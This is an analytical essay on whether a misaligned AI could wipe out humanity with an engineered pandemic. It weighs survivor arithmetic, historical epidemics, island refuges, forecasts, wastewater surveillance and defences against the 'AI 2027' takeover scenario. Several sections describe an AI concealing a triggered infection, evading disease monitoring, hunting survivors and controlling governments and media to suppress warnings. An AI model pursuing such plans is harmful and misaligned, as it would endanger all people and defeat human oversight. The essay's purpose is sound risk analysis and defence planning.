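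An epidemic kills N × a × f people, where N is the population, a the attack rate and f the infection fatality rate. The number of survivors is therefore

survivors = N × (1 − a) + N × a × (1 − f).

The first term counts the people who never catch the disease, and the second counts those who catch it and recover. Both must be tiny for humanity to go extinct. The table applies the formula to a world of 8.2 billion people.

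| Share ever infected | Share of infected who die | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 820 million |
| 99% | 100% | 82 million |
| 100% | 99% | 82 million |
| 99% | 99% | 163 million |
| 99.99% | 100% | 820,000 |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 1.6 million |
| 99.99994% | 100% | about 5,000 |

The share of humanity a disease kills is the share it infects multiplied by the share of infected people who die. Reach therefore matters as much as lethality, though discussions of engineered pandemics tend to focus on lethality. A disease that killed everyone it infected would still leave 82 million people alive if 1% of humanity never caught it.

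Small differences in these percentages also mean large differences in the number of survivors. Raising the death rate from 99% to 99.99% would cut the number of survivors from 82 million to 820,000. Reaching 5,000 would require a further 164-fold reduction. Each step is likely to be harder than the one before, since the people still alive are the ones who were hardest to reach or had unusual resistance.

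Epidemics tend to stop before they have infected everyone, even when nobody takes precautions. Epidemiologists write R0 for the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and no measures are taken. As people die or recover with immunity, each new case comes into contact with fewer people who can still catch the disease, and the epidemic shrinks once the average falls below one. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the share s of people who escape infection satisfies

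s = e^(−R0 × (1 − s)).

In the standard epidemic model, about 20% of people escape infection if R0, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, is 2. If R0 is 3, about 6% escape, which would be nearly 490 million people today. A higher R0 leaves fewer, but the model assumes that everyone mixes, so its estimates don't apply to a village that has no visitors.

The same problem applies to Vermeer's suggestion of using several pathogens at once. Someone who recovered from one disease might die of another, so a combination could greatly reduce the number of people who survive infection. It would do less to reduce the number who are never infected, because a community that lets nobody in keeps out every disease that travels with people. As the RAND team points out, an attacker might also combine disease with other weapons, so that disease alone would not have to kill as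 large a share of people. That may be a more plausible route to extinction, but the attacker would need to have those weapons and be able to use them after the epidemic.

### How many survivors would be enough

A species can die out even if some of its members survive the initial disaster. A storm, a bad harvest or a run of childless couples can wipe out a very small population, and inbreeding makes each generation less healthy. Nobody knows the exact minimum viable population for humans.

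In Scientific American, Vermeer puts the smallest viable human population at a few thousand people. The forecasting tournament discussed below counted a world population under 5,000 as extinction. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* (MacPhee and Greenwood, 2013), a review of disease in animals, puts the smallest viable population at about 50 to 500 individuals.

These figures differ by as much as a factor of 100, but the choice between them has little effect on the argument. A plague would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to leave 5,000 people, and about 99.9999994% to leave 50. No recorded epidemic has come close to either percentage.

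Humanity's chance of recovering may depend more on where the survivors live than on how many there are. Five thousand people on one island could marry, farm and teach their children, but the same number scattered around the world in groups of ten might never find each other. If a disease reached everyone and a few people happened to survive infection, we would expect them to be scattered. A disease that failed to reach isolated places would tend to spare whole communities, with their families, tools and fields intact. That would leave humanity better placed to recover than if the same number of people had survived infection.

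The RAND report warns, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, that the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population survived, because a much smaller humanity would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. This is a serious concern for humanity's long-term prospects, but it gives less support to an argument about sudden victory, since the next catastrophe might be centuries away.

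### The human record

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 1% to 5% of the world's population, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes of human extinction. The same share today would be 82 million to 410 million people. The Black Death was far deadlier where it struck, and historians commonly estimate that it killed a third to a half of Europe's population.

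The highest estimated death rate for a whole region comes from the Americas. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population after European colonists brought new diseases. People faced several diseases to which they had no previous exposure, while colonisation disrupted their societies. If the same share of the world's population died now, about 820 million people would survive.

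ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. History is a less reliable guide to engineered pandemics, because biotechnology might produce agents more dangerous than any in nature, and the record of natural epidemics can't be used to estimate how much more dangerous. The record is also unavoidably biased, since nobody would be here to study it if a disease had ever killed everyone.

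Modern conditions raise the risk from disease in some ways and lower it in others. Forecasters who debated the question in 2022 noted that air travel spreads infection faster and that older populations may be more vulnerable. They also pointed to antibiotics, vaccines and disease surveillance as protections, and most of them put the risk from natural pathogens below its historical rate.

### Diseases that have helped to destroy animal species

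The record for other species doesn't have the survivorship bias of the human record, because we can study extinct ones. Infectious disease contributed to 31 of the 833 known animal and plant extinctions between 1500 and 2008 (3.7%). McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, think this is probably an underestimate. Infections are easy to overlook, and an extinct species may leave no bodies to examine.

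The clearest case of disease causing an extinction is that of *Partula turgida*, a Polynesian land snail. A parasite killed its last known members in a captive colony at London Zoo. This is weak evidence that disease could kill all humans, because an introduced predatory snail had already eliminated the species in the wild and the remaining population was hardly viable.

The evidence from Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, is stronger. Black rats arrived there by ship in 1899, and within about a decade both native species of rat had vanished. Observers at the time described sick nocturnal rats wandering about in daylight. A century later, researchers tested museum specimens and found a parasite carried by black rats in one of the native species, but only in specimens collected after the black rats arrived. All the specimens of the other native species dated from before 1899, so the claim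 that disease killed it too is an inference. When MacPhee and Greenwood wrote their review, they considered this the only study to have properly identified disease as the primary cause of any mammal's extinction.

In Hawaii, at least 12 species of land birds disappeared around the turn of the twentieth century, and McCallum and colleagues regard mosquito-borne disease as a likely cause. Several of the surviving species live only high in the mountains, where it is too cold for the disease to spread. They survived, without deliberately isolating themselves, because part of their range was out of the infection's reach.

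Most of these victims lived in small populations on islands they could not leave. Humans live on every continent and can understand what is killing them, so a rat confined to one island is a poor comparison. A much more widespread animal can survive devastating disease. The saiga antelope of central Asia still exists despite mass die-offs that have killed up to 60% of the species at a time.

A skin fungus of amphibians is the best counterexample, because it has spread across continents. McCallum and colleagues credit it with more than 70 extinctions and about 500 endangered species, more than any other pathogen of vertebrates, but the evidence for individual species is often limited. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* reports that researchers had confirmed that the fungus caused illness in only 15% of the 421 species listed as threatened by it. It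 may also have caused illness in the others, but the necessary tests may never have been done. The example at least shows that disease can drive species to extinction on continents as well as islands, though not whether any disease could do the same to a species as numerous and widespread as ours.

### Why very deadly diseases tend to die out

People who doubt the pathogen route often argue that a disease can be very deadly or very widespread, but not both. One reason they give is that if transmission depends on how crowded the hosts are, every death makes the next infection less likely. McCallum and colleagues explain that in simple models the population eventually becomes too sparse to sustain the infection, and the pathogen disappears before its host does. MacPhee and Greenwood similarly conclude that a disease that kills 50 to 75% of a population would leave a few scattered or immune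 animals and then run out of new ones to infect.

A second reason is that milder strains of a pathogen may replace deadlier ones over many generations. Natural selection favours the strains that infect the most new hosts, and a strain that kills quickly may have less chance to spread than a milder one that lets its host keep moving about and meeting others.

Pathogens do tend to become milder over time, but not always. Selection for spread makes a pathogen milder only when killing the host hinders its spread, which varies by disease. Selection also takes time, so a disease could do enormous damage before a milder strain becomes common, as the history of the Americas suggests.

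The argument that a disease dies out as its hosts become scarce also has exceptions. The amphibian fungus can keep killing a susceptible frog species even when few are left, because more tolerant species in the same water carry it. Some infections also depend less on crowding than simple models assume. A very small population can also die out by chance before the disease does.

Even so, MacPhee and Greenwood think a single outbreak could destroy a species only under the most extreme conditions. They consider it much more likely that repeated outbreaks over several years would reduce the species to a few animals, which some unrelated misfortune would then kill. The claimed trade-off is best read as a reason to expect that no natural disease will kill everyone. It is much weaker evidence about an engineered disease, which selection would not have shaped in the same way. But the difficulty of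 reaching isolated people does not depend on a disease's origin.

### Islands and other refuges

The best historical evidence that isolation works comes from the South Pacific during the 1918 influenza pandemic. American Samoa began a strict maritime quarantine that November, holding everyone on arriving ships for five days. When influenza reached the territory in 1920, officials recorded no deaths from it among about 8,000 people. Neighbouring Western Samoa had no such quarantine and lost 19 to 22% of its population, the highest death rate recorded for any country or territory in the pandemic.

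*Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) compared 11 island jurisdictions. The four that had used strict quarantine all delayed the arrival of influenza and had lower death rates than the rest. Influenza did not reach Tasmania until August 1919, and it killed fewer than one person in a thousand there. Influenza entered Fiji and Tahiti after they let passengers without symptoms come ashore.

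The study is limited as evidence because the islands also differed in wealth, crowding and perhaps existing immunity, and McLeod and colleagues could not separate these effects from the benefit of quarantine. The virus may also have become milder by the time it reached the protected islands. Quarantine only delayed influenza, which eventually reached all four.

The 1918 pandemic reached remote islands because most people elsewhere survived and ships kept sailing. A disease that killed almost everyone on the mainland would also stop most of the traffic that could carry it to an island. A refuge would therefore be in most danger early on, while ships and aircraft were still running. Any refuge that stayed uninfected through that period would face much less risk from chance arrivals, although an AI might spread the disease there deliberately.

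More recently, most Pacific islands closed their borders quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* cites an analysis in which Oceania had the lowest excess mortality (deaths above the number normally expected) of any region from January 2020 to September 2022. Researchers disagree about how much the border closures contributed, and one study found no evidence in favour of closing borders to international travel.

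A refuge need not be small or remote. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2023) draws lessons from the first two years of COVID-19 and, according to *How will humans survive a global catastrophe?* (Judd, 2022), counts both China and Western Australia as successful refuges. China succeeded despite having long land borders and more than a billion inhabitants. But COVID-19 killed a small share of those it infected, and one leak did not mean the end of the refuge. Against a far deadlier disease, people would have more reason to follow the rules, but a mistake would do much more harm.

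Other researchers have looked for the best places to prepare as refuges. Nick Wilson of the University of Otago argues that a closed, self-sufficient island could shelter a technically skilled population able to repopulate the earth after an engineered pandemic. He and his co-author considered only island nations with more than 250,000 people, because they thought a larger population would be more likely to restart civilisation. A later analysis, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, scored the candidates from 0 to 1 on 14 measures. Australia scored highest (0.71), followed by New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58).

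These scores are rankings, so a 0.71 does not mean a 71% chance of survival. They also concern keeping a technological society going, which is harder than avoiding extinction. A much poorer and smaller community could be enough to preserve the species. Turchin and Green add in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that islands have weaknesses, including tsunamis and diseases carried by birds.

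Refuges are therefore a strong defence against a disease left to spread by itself. The disease would have to reach every island, ship at sea and isolated settlement before it closed to outsiders, or enter later. People elsewhere could also avoid infection with protective equipment, if they had it and used it in time. However, past experience with refuges doesn't include an opponent deliberately searching for places the disease had missed.

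### What forecasters expect

The most detailed forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting short-term events. Participants estimated the probability that engineered pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median estimate was 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among experts on biological risk (Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*).

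The participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, meaning that engineered pathogens would kill at least 10% of humanity within five years. Here the superforecasters said 0.8% and the experts 3%. The two groups were thus within a factor of four on the catastrophe but a factor of 100 apart on extinction. Dividing one median by the other gives a rough idea of how they saw the connection. For the superforecasters, about one such catastrophe in 80 would end in extinction. For the experts, it would be one in three. (This is only an approximation, since the medians may come from different people.)

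Most of the disagreement, then, was about whether a terrible engineered pandemic would go on to kill nearly everyone. We can't see the reasons because the organisers asked for no written explanations of the extinction forecasts, fearing that participants would spread dangerous ideas.

The expert figure is also weak evidence. It comes from the tournament's final survey, which only seven of the 14 biological-risk experts completed. Eight of the 14 were graduate students, and the organisers had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, so the sample probably over-represented people who were already worried. There were more superforecasters, but nobody has shown that skill at predicting the next year or two carries over to predictions about the end of the century.

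Williams compares the results with older estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord (in *The Precipice*, 2020), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), and the forecasting site Metaculus (2021). The table's figures for the tournament groups combine natural and engineered pathogens.

| Source | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 3.3% | Existential catastrophe by 2120 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 2.05% | Human extinction by 2100 |
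| Tournament experts on biological risk, 2022 | 1.01% | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 |
| Metaculus, 2021 | 0.17% | Population decline of more than 95% by 2100 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.012% | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 |

The estimates are for different outcomes. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse that leaves people alive, so it should be higher than an estimate of extinction alone. The Metaculus question could resolve as "yes" with 400 million people still living. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts Ord's estimate with the view of the researchers Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Piers Millett, who considered extinction caused mainly by an engineered agent extremely unlikely but not impossible. He thinks the more plausible extinction scenarios combine one or more pathogens with other factors.

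*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports a newer survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, which reflects more recent worries about AI but concerns a far smaller disaster. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain skill levels, such as matching expert teams on a test of virology problems. A toll of 100,000 would be about one person in 82,000 worldwide.

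All of these forecasts combine the probability that someone will launch such an attack with the probability that it would succeed. Few people want to kill everyone, and a government that released a plague could expect it to spread back across the border. Both facts lower the estimates, but neither is evidence about how well a determined attacker would do. For an AI that had already decided to attack, only the second probability matters, so its chance of success could be much higher than 0.01%, or higher than 1%, without contradicting the forecasts.

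The tournament's participants rated AI as more likely than biological threats to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests a possible reason: even the worst pandemic might miss some remote islands and uncontacted peoples of the Amazon, whereas an AI could deliberately hunt for survivors. A plague released by an AI would count as both an AI threat and a biological one, and the published medians do not show how many forecasters had that scenario in mind.

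## How long an epidemic takes and how much warning it gives

A disease that eventually killed everyone would not be a sudden victory if people had time to recognise the attack and respond. In Yudkowsky's story they have no time, because everyone dies at once. If the deaths came over several weeks, the people still alive could isolate themselves, investigate and strike back. Even fatally infected people with a week to live could help, for example by cutting the power to a data centre.

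The nanomachines also need time to spread, but the story assumes a timer that keeps them harmless until they have reached almost everyone. An ordinary disease has no timer, so its first victims fall sick or die before most people are infected. The length of the warning is roughly the time the disease takes to reach nearly everyone, minus the time an infected person takes to become noticeably ill.

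### How long the growth takes

Suppose that 1,000 people have caught a disease and that the total doubles every three days. For about half of humanity, or 4 billion people, to catch it, the total has to grow by a factor of 4 million. That takes about 22 doublings:

log₂(4,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 22

22 × 3 days = 66 days

| Day | People infected so far | Share of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 in 8.2 million |
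| 15 | 32,000 | 1 in 256,000 |
| 30 | 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 45 | 33 million | 1 in 250 |
| 60 | 1 billion | 1 in 8 |
| 66 | 4.2 billion | 1 in 2 |

Most infections come at the very end. On day 45, about two-thirds of the way through, only one person in 250 has caught the disease. If it killed people three weeks after infection, the first 1,000 would be dead by day 21. Only about one person in 64,000 would have caught it by then, and it would need another 45 days to reach half of humanity. To give no such warning, the disease would have to spread for more than two months without making enough people ill for doctors to notice.

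The calculation ignores the slowdown as a disease runs out of people to infect. The logistic curve, a simple model that includes this slowdown, gives 69 days to reach half of humanity, 89 days to reach 99% and 109 days to reach 99.99%. Even these times are too short, because the model assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else and that infected people stay infectious indefinitely. A more contagious disease with half the doubling time, a day and a half, would only cut the 66 days to 33.

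### The pace of COVID-19

In a fast outbreak that has caught people unprepared, cases can realistically double every three days. *The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe* reports average doubling times that short early in the pandemic.

China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Scientists had published the genome of the virus by 11 January 2020, and the Chinese government locked down Wuhan on 23 January. An epidemic that doubles every three days would double fewer than four times between the first report and the genome's publication, and fewer than eight times between the first report and the lockdown. The first person received a fully tested vaccine outside a trial on 8 December 2020, 343 days after the first report and more than five times as long as the 66 days in the example.

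Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* that scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but that nobody could manufacture and distribute it faster than a deliberately released pandemic would spread. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States in the first 100 days after scientists sequenced it. A vaccine that took 100 days to develop would therefore arrive too late for many people. But omicron, one of the fastest-spreading viruses of modern times, still took over three months to infect half of one continent, even though most people weren't isolating themselves.

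People can change their behaviour much sooner than they can get a vaccine. European countries imposed lockdowns an average of nine days after their first deaths, by which time an epidemic doubling every three days would have grown eightfold. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, point out that control measures also take a long time to show any effect. Even so, these late and improvised measures interrupted the epidemic before it reached most people. Antibody surveys after the first wave generally found that less than 10% of a country's population had caught the virus.

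The measures did not last, and the virus eventually reached most people. But COVID-19 killed fewer than 1% of those it infected, and many people judged that the restrictions did more harm than good. Few would think so if the disease killed half of those it infected.

### Wildfire and stealth pandemics

Esvelt and three colleagues describe two kinds of pandemic that could bring down civilisation, "wildfire" and "stealth", in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

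A wildfire pandemic is highly lethal and so contagious that it would infect most essential workers, the people who keep food, water, power and law enforcement going, despite the precautions now available to them. If too many of them died, or refused to work because they reasonably feared dying, society would collapse. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that something like this refusal to work began in hospitals during the 2003 SARS outbreak, which killed about 10% of patients. Doctors and nurses with young children came under pressure to stay at home, so the staff on the wards tended to be young and childless.

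An AI that started a wildfire pandemic would give up concealment, because everyone would know about the disease within weeks. Fear of infection would keep workers away from power stations, but it would also make people avoid one another. Esvelt and his colleagues think that most people could stay safely at home if essential workers had good enough protective equipment, and that countries could then eradicate the virus within their borders.

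A stealth pandemic spreads widely with few symptoms and does severe harm years later. Esvelt compares it to HIV, if HIV had spread as easily as a respiratory infection. In that case, almost everyone would have caught the disease before the first people fell seriously ill.

That would let the AI attack without warning, but it would have to wait years for its victory, and in that time people could discover the infection or build a rival AI. The deaths would probably be spread out too, because incubation periods tend to vary in proportion to their length. If the slowest cases take twice as long to develop as the fastest, the gap between them is ten days when the fastest take ten days, but ten years when the fastest take ten years. The first deaths would alert everybody else. Esvelt thinks it very possible that the whole research community would turn to finding a treatment once it knew of the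 infection, since many people from every discipline dropped their other work to fight COVID-19. He also points out that HIV is no longer a death sentence. Researchers might not succeed in time, but they would have a chance, which they don't have in Yudkowsky's story.

Both scenarios concern the collapse of civilisation and are not meant to explain how a disease could kill everyone. Anyone who uses them to explain extinction also has to show how the survivors would die.

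### Early-warning systems

In a stealth pandemic, hospitals would see nothing unusual at first, so the warning would have to come from detecting the pathogen, for example in wastewater, which carries traces of infection even from people without symptoms. Public-health researchers began using wastewater to track polio in the 1930s, and the method spread around the world during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Brown University Pandemic Center counts more than 3,000 monitoring sites in 58 countries.

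Most surveillance programmes test for particular known pathogens, which is fast and relatively cheap. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also find a pathogen that nobody was looking for. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) says that it costs more and usually takes at least several days.

Esvelt proposes recognising an unfamiliar threat among all this material by looking for growth. Any pathogen carries genetic material and must become more common to cause a pandemic, so its sequences should turn up more and more often, in a roughly exponential pattern. Some false alarms are inevitable. Analysts monitoring wastewater from aircraft toilets, for instance, might see a sudden rise in plant viruses because an airline had changed its lettuce supplier. But scientists know of only about 200 viruses that infect humans, and Esvelt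 thinks a small team of experts could examine every new sequence that was spreading.

He has made two different claims about how well monitoring would work against a very capable adversary. In *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, he says it would reveal the threat even if the adversary were superhuman. He told 80,000 Hours that he was confident of detection "unless we're talking superintelligent design capability". The claims may refer to different steps. A spreading organism has to become more common no matter who designed it, which supports the stronger claim. But experts also have to judge whether the organism is dangerous, and a superintelligence might understand its biology better than they do. The exception matters here because the pathogen route usually involves a superintelligence.

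Esvelt also estimated that a system able to detect an infection carried by one in 1,000 air travellers would probably cost less than a billion dollars a year. In the doubling example, one person in 1,000 worldwide would have the disease about 27 days before it reached half of humanity. Air travellers would probably catch a new disease earlier than most people, so the system might detect it sooner. In a stealth pandemic, detection could come years before the first deaths.

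By 2026, parts of such a system were operating. In the United States, about $360 million a year in federal funding had supported roughly 1,500 sites, which covered 45% of the population to some degree. Adalja and colleagues report that funding fell to about $155 million in the 2026 fiscal year and that the president requested $70 million for 2027. They recommend restoring the earlier level.

Untargeted sequencing is at an earlier stage. The main American network, CASPER, collected 1,206 samples from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). Its first detection of wild measles came from a single case in an area of more than a million people. In March 2026, SecureBio Detection (2026), a CASPER partner, said the network had since detected measles 21 times. Lungfish's *2025 Annual Report*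 (2026) describes measles detections in two states before anyone had reported a case there. The method can therefore find a rare infection, although measles is a known virus and so easier to recognise than a new one.

CASPER's shortest time from collecting a sample to notifying health officials was seven days. An infection that doubled every three days would grow about fivefold in that time. SecureBio Detection expects to reduce the delay to five days and, with enough investment, to three, during which the infection would only double. It already uses AI models to check sequences flagged by its software, which has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80%.

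Early warning helps only if governments act on it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) warns that they need to prepare decision rules and response plans while they build the detection technology, which could otherwise become "an expensive data generator". Responding to a stealth pandemic would be especially hard, because officials would have to ask people who felt well to take burdensome precautions. Esvelt thinks that most biologists would recognise the danger from the genome, but he doubts that this alone would persuade an elected government. He recommends briefing defence officials and recruiting trusted experts years in advance.

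### The attack in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, combines the hidden spread of a stealth pandemic with the simultaneous deaths of the nanotechnology story. In the "race" ending, one of two, the leading American AI company keeps using a system that its own researchers suspect of working against them, and misaligned AI takes over. In 2030, an engineered infection spreads unnoticed until almost everyone has it. A later signal then triggers it, most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

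Like the timer in Yudkowsky's story, the signal allows the infection to spread slowly without giving the victims time to respond, because nobody falls ill until nearly everyone is infected. No known disease behaves like this. Epidemics are good evidence that an infection can spread around the world, but no evidence that one could remain harmless in billions of people and then kill them all on the same day.

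The lack of a precedent is consistent with the story, in which the AI has been far more intelligent than any human for about two years by 2030. Readers who accept that may also accept that it could design such a thing. But the attack then depends on speculative technology as well as superintelligence, so it is not a more down-to-earth alternative to nanotechnology.

The scenario also requires that nobody detects an infection carried by almost everyone on Earth, or that nobody who detects it can raise the alarm. The passage about the attack doesn't mention disease surveillance. If early-warning systems like those of 2026 had kept growing, the infection's genetic material would appear in samples worldwide, and Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that unnoticed global spread would then be very doubtful. The best answer to this objection is that the AI already has so much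 influence over governments and the media that a warning would have no effect, but that answer depends on political control rather than the biology of the disease.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepts that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, including a biological one, if a rival company had a trustworthy AI to help build the defences. But he expects that power would by then be too concentrated for such a rival to keep up. He says he could also imagine events turning out "more like a messy war than a clean bioweapon decapitation strike", and explains that he and his colleagues had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple.

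## Whether people could be kept from responding

An ordinary epidemic would give people weeks of warning, and a hidden one might give them years if disease surveillance caught it. People could use that time to stop the disease from spreading or to act against the AI that released it. An AI that chose the pathogen route would have to prevent both.

The most detailed argument that such an attack might fail comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in his reply to *AI 2027*. He leaves aside how soon superintelligence will arrive and whether it would be dangerous by default. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are today, even though it includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that a world that could cure ageing could also protect itself against infection.

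### The arithmetic of countermeasures

Buterin suggests that cleaner indoor air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold. Tests running constantly in the background could tell people within hours that they were infected, and prompt isolation might cut it another threefold. Treatments that strengthen the immune system of the airways in general might add a factor of 1.5. Together they give

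4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18,

which is near the top of the 10- to 20-fold cut that he estimates overall. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. The range often given for the R0 of measles is 12 to 18, and dividing by 18 brings it down to between about 0.7 and 1. Below 1 an epidemic shrinks, so measles would die out across nearly all of that range and hold steady at the very top. A tenfold cut would not be enough, because it would leave between 1.2 and 1.8.

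The R0 range of 12 to 18 for measles is uncertain. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* analysed 172 studies from 57 countries, and fewer than 13% produced a median estimate in that range. The estimates ran from 0.93 to 147. Some of that variation probably comes from flaws in the surveys, but R0 also depends on how people live, so measures that stop a disease in one place may not stop it in another.

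The factor for air is the easiest of Buterin's three to check. In the simplest model, the air in a room mixes evenly, and the concentration of infectious particles is inversely proportional to the rate at which they are removed. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, a fourfold cut requires the equivalent of six more changes an hour. Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne pathogens but hardly penetrates skin. In *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* (2026), Jeff Kaufman calculates that one $500 lamp in a room of 30 square metres would be equivalent to about ten air changes an hour, averaged over 11,000 hours of use. Together with the ventilation, that would cut the concentration nearly sixfold, so a factor of four looks reasonable for a room with the equipment. Infections would probably fall by less, since two people talking face to face share air before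 a lamp or filter can clean it.

The threefold cut from isolation is more demanding. Infected people would have to learn they were infected before causing a third of the infections they otherwise would, and then avoid everyone, including their families. Tests would also have to detect a disease that nobody had seen before.

Multiplying the factors assumes that each measure removes the same proportion of infections whether or not the others are in place, which may not hold. Clean air works best against infections that cross a room, so many of the remaining infections would pass between people who live together. Testing may prevent fewer of these, because a household has little time to separate after a positive test.

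### What happens with partial adoption

The factor of 18 applies only where people have all the measures. Suppose that the measures cover a share c of all transmission, cut it 18-fold there, and do nothing elsewhere. If everyone mixes evenly and the protection is scattered at random, the average number of people each case infects becomes

R = R0 × ((1 − c) + c/18).

When c is 50%, R is about 53% of R0. A disease with an R0 of 3 would then have an R of about 1.6 and would still spread.

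| R0 without measures | R if measures cover half of transmission | R if they cover 90% | Coverage needed to stop the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 53% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.45 | 71% |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 88% |
| 12 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 97% |
| 18 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 100% |

Making the measures stronger would hardly change the half-coverage column. Perfect protection covering half of transmission would still leave 50% of it, instead of 53%. It is also generous to assume that the measures would be spread evenly. If one country had every measure and its neighbour had none, the disease would spread in the neighbour as though the measures did not exist.

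Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections* indicates what the people trying to build these defences consider achievable. Intercept is a $500 million philanthropic fund that aims to make colds and flu rare. It wants air-cleaning equipment that removes more than 75% of infectious particles, which corresponds to Buterin's factor of four, but it aims for the equipment to be used in just over half of the indoor spaces that matter most. It also wants a shot, spray or pill that prevents more than 75% of symptomatic respiratory infections, and it considers 60% uptake a realistic ceiling.

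If we treat those minimum targets as direct cuts in transmission, clean air would leave 62.5% of transmission and the preventative would leave 55%. Together they would leave about 34%, a threefold cut. A disease with an R0 of 3, at the top of the range Intercept gives for most seasonal respiratory viruses, would end up almost exactly at the threshold of 1. That would be a major public health achievement, but the reduction would still be about six times weaker than in Buterin's example.

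Preventing extinction, though, requires less than stopping an epidemic. In the standard model from earlier, about 490 million of the 8.2 billion people alive today would escape infection by a disease with an R0 of 3. If partial measures cut R to 1.6, the epidemic would still be the worst catastrophe in history, but about 37% of people, or three billion, would escape infection. The AI could release further diseases, but clean air would hinder those as well.

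Buterin's list does not include respirators, which people could start using on the day of an alarm. *The Four Pillars*, a biodefence plan based on research by Adin Richards and Damon Binder, favours elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. A typical one lets in less than 1% of particles, costs under $50, works for six months on the same filters and can be stored for more than ten years. If it filters exhaled air equally well, and an infected person and a healthy person each wear one, the healthy person's exposure falls 10,000-fold.

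The plan would give respirators first to people who have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running. Estimates of the number of these workers in the United States range from 12 million to 45 million. At $50 each, 40 million respirators would cost $2 billion. The protection would depend heavily on people keeping them on. If a respirator cut the dose a worker breathed in to a hundredth, taking it off for 5% of the time spent near infected people would raise that to about a seventeenth of the dose without one. *The Four Pillars* assumes that people would be careful if infection meant certain death, and that they would have safe places to eat and sleep.

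### Buterin's three preconditions

Whatever the equipment can do, somebody has to install it and keep it working against an opponent. Buterin says that defence on a large scale would need three things:

- local control of physical security, so that the attacking AI does not command every police force and army
- defences that the AI cannot hack and disable all at once
- a public that still wants to defend itself, which means that the AI must not control what everyone reads and believes

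He thinks the outcome for physical security is open. Some countries run their police centrally and others locally. Governments replacing their security systems for the age of AI could choose locally developed, open-source technology, or they could all depend on one supplier. Kokotajlo replies that local control might prevent a total victory in one strike but would not win the war. France, for example, might protect its power grid from a superintelligent hacker and still face an army of robots built by the two largest economies in the world.

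Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. He expects defenders to win eventually, because developers can run the same bug-finding AI on their own software and fix the bugs before releasing it. He concedes that in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies could not write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be weaker than *AI 2027* supposes. This is a fair point about what is possible, but it doesn't show that the defenders would get the secure code, because in the scenario all those copies work for the attacker.

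To counter mass persuasion, he suggests giving people AI assistants that are loyal to them and run on their own devices. An app in Taiwan already checks messages on a user's phone for scams and rumours. Since universal adoption would take too long, he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. Kokotajlo answers that in the scenario nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The only company close behind the leader is Chinese, its AI is misaligned too, and American leaders would not trust it anyway.

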